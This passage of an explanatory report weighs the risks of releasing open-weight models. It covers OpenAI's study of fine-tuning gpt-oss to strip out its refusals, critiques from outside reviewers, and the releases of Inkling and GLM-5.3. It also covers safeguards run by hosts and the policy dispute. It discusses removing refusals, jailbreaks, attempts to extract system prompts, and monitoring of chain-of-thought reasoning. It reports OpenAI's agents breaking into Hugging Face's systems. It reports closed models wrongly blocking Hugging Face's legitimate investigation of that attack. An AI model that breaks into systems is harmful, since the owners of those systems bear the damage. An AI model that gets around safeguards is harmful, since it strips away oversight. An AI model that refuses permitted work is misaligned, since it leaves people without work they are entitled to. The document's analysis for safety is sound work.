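Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. The improvement was within the margin of error, and the result was three percentage points below o3's, according to the model card. In five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out an entire attack, none of the models succeeded without hints.

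The original gpt-oss never refused in these cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula with an extra constant:

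chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α below 1, each additional attempt helps less than an independent one would. By the paper's estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Invented values of p = 0.2, the chance of success on one attempt, and α = 0.31 give about the same result, whereas independent attempts with the same p would pass 75% after seven. Someone searching public code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

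OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI also judged that the release wouldn't significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

### Absolute and marginal risk

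The researchers used the version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what someone might get out of o3 through jailbreaks. The public could use o3 only with its safeguards, so the result doesn't mean that attackers could already get as much help from it as from an altered gpt-oss. The comparison is more useful for judging capability, because OpenAI had placed o3 below High, and a model that is no more capable is probably below High too.

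The comparison with other open models is meant to assess marginal risk, the risk this release adds to that of models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors, and didn't give the competitors the same tools. If the altered gpt-oss scored 60 and an unaltered competitor scored 57, the gap would be three points, but the same fine-tuning and tools might also raise the competitor to 60. The test therefore probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added and understates how dangerous the existing open models could become.

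Small marginal risks can also add up when many developers each use them to justify a release. If ten releases in a row each scored three points above the best open model before it, no single release would seem very important, but together they would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm a model may cause after other people fine-tune it.

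### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a group that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. In response, OpenAI improved its method by replacing an outdated virology test, adding training data on faulty protocols, and creating the test that uses unpublished protocols.

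METR (2025) says its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and that OpenAI didn't ask it to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's main remaining concern is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four earlier biology tests, all except the one with published protocols. The judgment that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High may depend heavily on the skill that test measures, and outsiders can't check how much weight OpenAI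 gave it.

### Which attackers the study covers

The imagined attacker is far better equipped than most people who alter models. They have technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. OpenAI's researchers also used the company's own training software, which an outsider would not have. The study is therefore quite strong evidence about what attackers with fewer resources could do in 2025.

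OpenAI's researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Computing costs alone don't clearly rule out training from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or $8.4 million at an assumed $4 per hour, and the attacker's assumed budget was also seven figures. The assumption is still reasonable, because the attacker would also need trillions of tokens of data and the expertise to use them.

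METR points out a case the study did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. Someone else could build on that version and benefit from an investment they could not have made themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that the attacker they imagined might be able to get more out of the model than they did. Their training data was fairly small and included no real attacks on previously unknown software flaws. Their agents had a browser and, for the cyber tests, a terminal with common security tools, but more specialized software or several agents sharing the work might have raised the scores. They also mostly used one kind of further training, although they briefly tried others in cybersecurity and gained no more than four percentage points.

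Restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out might help an attacker too. OpenAI removed some hazardous texts before training and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had the full amount. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the researchers suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly from training on more biology. But halving a dataset is very different from removing a document completely, and they say that restoring the removed documents could still increase the model's abilities.

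No test in 2025 could cover attack methods invented later, and the weights will still be available when those methods appear. The cyber result is particularly hard to extend to newer models because general weaknesses as an agent held gpt-oss back. A model that manages its time and tools better might gain much more from the same training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. Fine-tuning didn't make gpt-oss dangerous in 2025, but that is weak evidence about what it would do to a model that starts at that level.

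### What OpenAI left to other companies

OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems around the model. The card says some companies will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections OpenAI builds into its own products.

An operator can give gpt-oss standing instructions, such as never to reveal a password, but users can override them more easily than with OpenAI's closed models. When users tried to extract the instructions themselves, gpt-oss-120b resisted 83.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that standing instructions may therefore do less to prevent jailbreaks than they do in its own services, and suggests that operators could fine-tune gpt-oss against the attacks they encounter.

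Companies also have to handle the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI deliberately didn't train this text to look acceptable, since such training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Companies can therefore build monitors that read the reasoning. But the reasoning can contain false or unsafe material, so OpenAI tells companies in the model card to filter or summarize it before showing it to users.

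This advice helps a company protect its customers, but OpenAI did not count it toward its conclusion about the worst case, because an attacker can ignore it.

### Inkling in July 2026

Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar approach for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it released on July 15, 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users.

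Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company's weapons and hacking tests included versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling didn't add material risk beyond what other open models already posed. The card gives no scores for the altered versions, so outsiders can check less than they can with gpt-oss.

The card gives scores for the released version, but a developer can learn little about a release from a refusal test. On StrongREJECT, presented here so that higher is safer, six open-weight models score 98.5% to 99.8% and three closed ones score 98.0% to 98.7%. The open models look at least as safe as the closed ones, even though anyone can retrain them.

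Thinking Machines says it isn't enough to find that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse. Customization is central to the product, since the company sells a service for fine-tuning Inkling. The model needs powerful hardware, but people can rent that hardware. A compressed version runs on eight H200 GPUs, which would cost $32 an hour at an hourly rate of $4 per GPU.

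The company is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, which it calls an open research question. It is particularly interested in capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, which a developer might reduce by selecting the training data or by further training afterwards. If this worked, the reduction would be in the weights, and a developer judging a release could count whatever part of it survived tampering. The results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that this is more likely to work for biology than for hacking.

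Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines advises companies to add content filters, monitoring and limits on how fast users can send requests. Its card says these are the best way to deal with Inkling's tendency to comply with some harmful requests framed as role-play.

### Which safeguards earn credit

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the same precaution for a family of fully open multilingual models. Its developers make a version of every release candidate with the refusals removed, evaluate it and give outside testers access to it. A single severe and likely risk can block the release.

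These assessments all follow the rule that a developer estimating the risk of publishing a model's weights should ignore safeguards that stay on its own servers. Dombrowski and colleagues measure effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of hazardous questions a model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and complies with 1% of the requests behind the developer's filters, the result is 0.6%. For a release, the developer should assume that attackers can raise compliance to nearly 100%, which gives about 60%. A better probe that halves the 1% would make the closed service safer but wouldn't change the estimate for the release.

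Refusals trained into the weights also deserve very little credit as a safeguard, since OpenAI's own researchers removed nearly all of them from gpt-oss. Gaps in the model's knowledge can deserve some credit if the developer has tested how hard they are to fill.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also says that worst-case assessments of open-weight models have to consider malicious fine-tuning, but few developers seem to have adopted evaluations designed for open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four approaches and looked for them in the evaluations of 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. They found all four for one family and none for most.

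## GLM-5.3: the same model behind an API and as a download

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API. Customers can't choose the program that runs the model, so the host's probes and clamps restrict them just as Anthropic's restrict users of Claude. If nearly everyone used large open models this way, publishing the weights would weaken such safeguards much less than the argument so far suggests.

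GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a good test of this objection. It has 753 billion weights, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, and is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai offered the model through its own service before it published the weights.

### Two weeks between the service and the download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

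The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, describes the order of release as partners first, then wider access and the API, then the weights. In practice the first two stages seem to have overlapped. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on August 15 that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, so subscribers may have had a more restricted version. Z.ai released the weights on August 28, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

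| Who had access | Safeguards in Z.ai's hands | Safeguards in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security partners | Choice of partners, controlled environments | Trained refusals |
| Subscribers and API customers | Screening of requests, monitoring, identity checks for sensitive functions | Trained refusals |
| Anyone with the download | The licence | Trained refusals, which holders can try to remove |

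CNA doesn't specify whether Z.ai's monitoring reads activations or only text. Either way, it runs on Z.ai's servers and isn't in the download.

The limit on sensitive functions doesn't seem to have lasted either. Z.ai's model card for the download, *GLM-5.3*, reports 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai announced the same scores on August 14, so the published weights probably have the same abilities, although Z.ai may have copied the scores without testing the final version again.

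*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the published model.

A temporary restriction can still have lasting benefits if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But two weeks is a short time to write that many fixes and get people to install them.

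### What a host can do

A host has its own copy of the weights and its own serving stack, so it can train a probe on the model's activations, clamp a direction, filter the text and end a reply. It can also check who its customers are and refuse some. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the host can update its defences for every customer at once, which Z.ai can't do for people who run their own copies.

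The computing overhead can be low, since most single tools in the OrigaMI tests slowed the server by only a percent or two. But a probe for the previous model, GLM-5.2, may not work as well on GLM-5.3, which has the same base model but more training. A host would also need to retest its probe if it switched to one of the 37 quantized versions listed on Hugging Face, which store the weights with fewer bits.

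A text classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's activations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that hosts could use to check text and images against rules written in plain language.

Tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that these extra safeguards would often be needed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded that model and ran it on its own cloud servers without adding any safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack, although each task could run to 300 messages.

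The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks or on biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The two sets of GLM results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten, didn't state a malicious purpose. The article doesn't specify whether SaferAI used Z.ai's service or a downloaded copy. If SaferAI used the service, Z.ai wasn't blocking requests it could have blocked.

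A host's probe could in principle catch an attack that the model would help with. But Google's researchers found that requests from attackers and defenders look similar, so a strict host would also turn away people with legitimate work.

Z.ai kept some legal influence over the largest hosts. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the GLM-5.3 licence requires a company that sells access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai sets the scope of the review. The condition would cover Amazon or Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, which hosts GLM-5.2 and has much lower revenue. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion weights, under the MIT licence, without this condition.

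### The hardware for a private copy

At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up

753 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1,506 GB

The card also lists an eight-bit format, which needs one byte per weight, or about 753 GB. Six Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 GB of memory each, can hold these weights, but a server also needs room for the KV cache. A standard machine with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which leaves about 375 GB for the cache and other data. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in this format on rented H200s and newer GPUs.

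At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, eight H200s cost $768 a day, or about $23,000 a month. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. This reduces the computation, but the server still needs quick access to all the weights. At four bits per weight, the model would need about 377 GB and fit on some expensive workstations, though it would run slowly and perhaps less accurately.

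These costs support the objection, since someone who wants a few answers a day will almost certainly use a host. But a company can easily afford a private copy, and so can a criminal group that needs one for a day. Someone who rents GPUs also chooses the program that runs on them. The cloud company may know who the customer is, but it doesn't normally inspect the prompts.

Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, but we can't work out from this what share of use passes through hosts, since a host may download the model once and serve 100,000 people. The price of hardware suggests that hosts handle most everyday use, though this is only indirect evidence.

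### Customers who can go elsewhere

Unlike a person whom Anthropic bans from Claude, someone banned by one provider of an open-weight model can often get the same model from a competitor that ignores the ban. Dataconomy lists Z.ai's API, Cloudflare and more than 20 coding tools as ways to use GLM-5.2, although some of the tools may send requests to the same servers. Other companies also compete to offer the newer GLM-5.3. Qubrid AI (2026) advertised it as "coming soon" while Z.ai was still holding back access for its safety tests.

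Suppose ten hosts offer a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of running a good misuse probe. The chance that all ten do is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

A persistent user therefore has about an 89% chance of finding at least one host without a good probe. Even if all ten hosts had one, the user could still rent GPUs and run the model without one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI will probably notice and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can notice one who runs GLM-5.2 privately.

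The objection is about the share of all use, but governments care most about the small share that does serious harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the model, 900 of them start with a host, and the hosts' safeguards stop 810 at first. If half of those 810 switch to a private copy or a careless host, the safeguards stop only 405. That is still useful, but the people who switch are likely to be the more skilled and determined ones.

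The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts part of the objection, saying that the hardware and expertise needed for the largest models concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers. But a host could serve a copy whose safeguards someone else had removed, and its customers would then need neither the expertise nor the hardware.

### Green, yellow and red

Concordia AI and Z.ai based their framework on an earlier one for frontier models in general. The earlier framework relies on identity checks, limits on what goes into and comes out of an API, and oversight of where customers use the model. All three require the developer to control access. After a release, the developer also can no longer observe misuse or trace it to a user. Labels that a server adds to AI-generated content become optional too.

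Concordia AI and Z.ai still recommend add-on safeguards against accidental and unskilled misuse, for the same reasons as the UK AI Security Institute. One example is a guard model, which checks prompts and replies. It may catch a harmful answer after harmless fine-tuning has weakened the main model's refusals.

The framework divides models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards:

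| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered for misuse | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for example by offering an API while evaluating the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

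The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed model can stay there for years while its developer relies on probes, filters and account checks. An open model's developer has to either keep control of the weights or reduce the risk enough to publish them without these protections.

The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't assign it to a zone. One reading is that the model was yellow on August 14 and green two weeks later. More safety training could have contributed to the change, and so could fixing software flaws, because the framework also considers how well society can withstand an attack. But Z.ai's model card gives no refusal rates and no results for a version of the model with refusals removed. The framework calls worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, a necessary step before publishing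 weights. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check them. Z.ai also helped write the framework, which uses its release as an example.

### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking governments not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that the letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

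Hugging Face's experience that month is the best example for their side. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A closed-model developer could avoid this by exempting trusted defenders, as Anthropic does for some biology companies, but the exemption would have to be in place before the emergency.

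Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Next Web, which reports the exchange, also quotes Papadatos as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". One successful investigation shows that open models can help defenders, but we can't conclude from it whether they help attackers more.

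The letter also says that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was at least as likely. The research on activations gives each side some support. Anthropic and Google developed their misuse probes on closed models, but outsiders needed the weights to test activation capping on Llama and Qwen and to show how easily circuit breakers can be removed. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

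The case for competition is partly about price and partly about who controls the technology. GLM-5.2 costs about a sixth as much as GPT-5.5 for similar coding tasks, according to a VentureBeat estimate that Dataconomy cites. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most countries can't train advanced models themselves and only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs. Open weights let these countries adapt a model without depending entirely on a foreign provider.

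Gomes also argues that restrictions could make misuse harder to see by pushing people toward unmonitored tools. He cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. This shows that people get around bans at work, but not that limiting open weights would have the same effect. Gomes notes that people who run models locally are already beyond the reach of cloud monitoring. He thinks subsidized access to monitored cloud services would keep more people where their use can be checked for misuse, although those determined to avoid oversight would still leave. He prefers to publish weights and put the controls in the chips, which would need locked hardware that no major developer yet requires for a release.

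For now, defenders' main protection is the delay between closed and open models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four to seven months behind the closed models it matched on cyber tasks. AISI urged defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.
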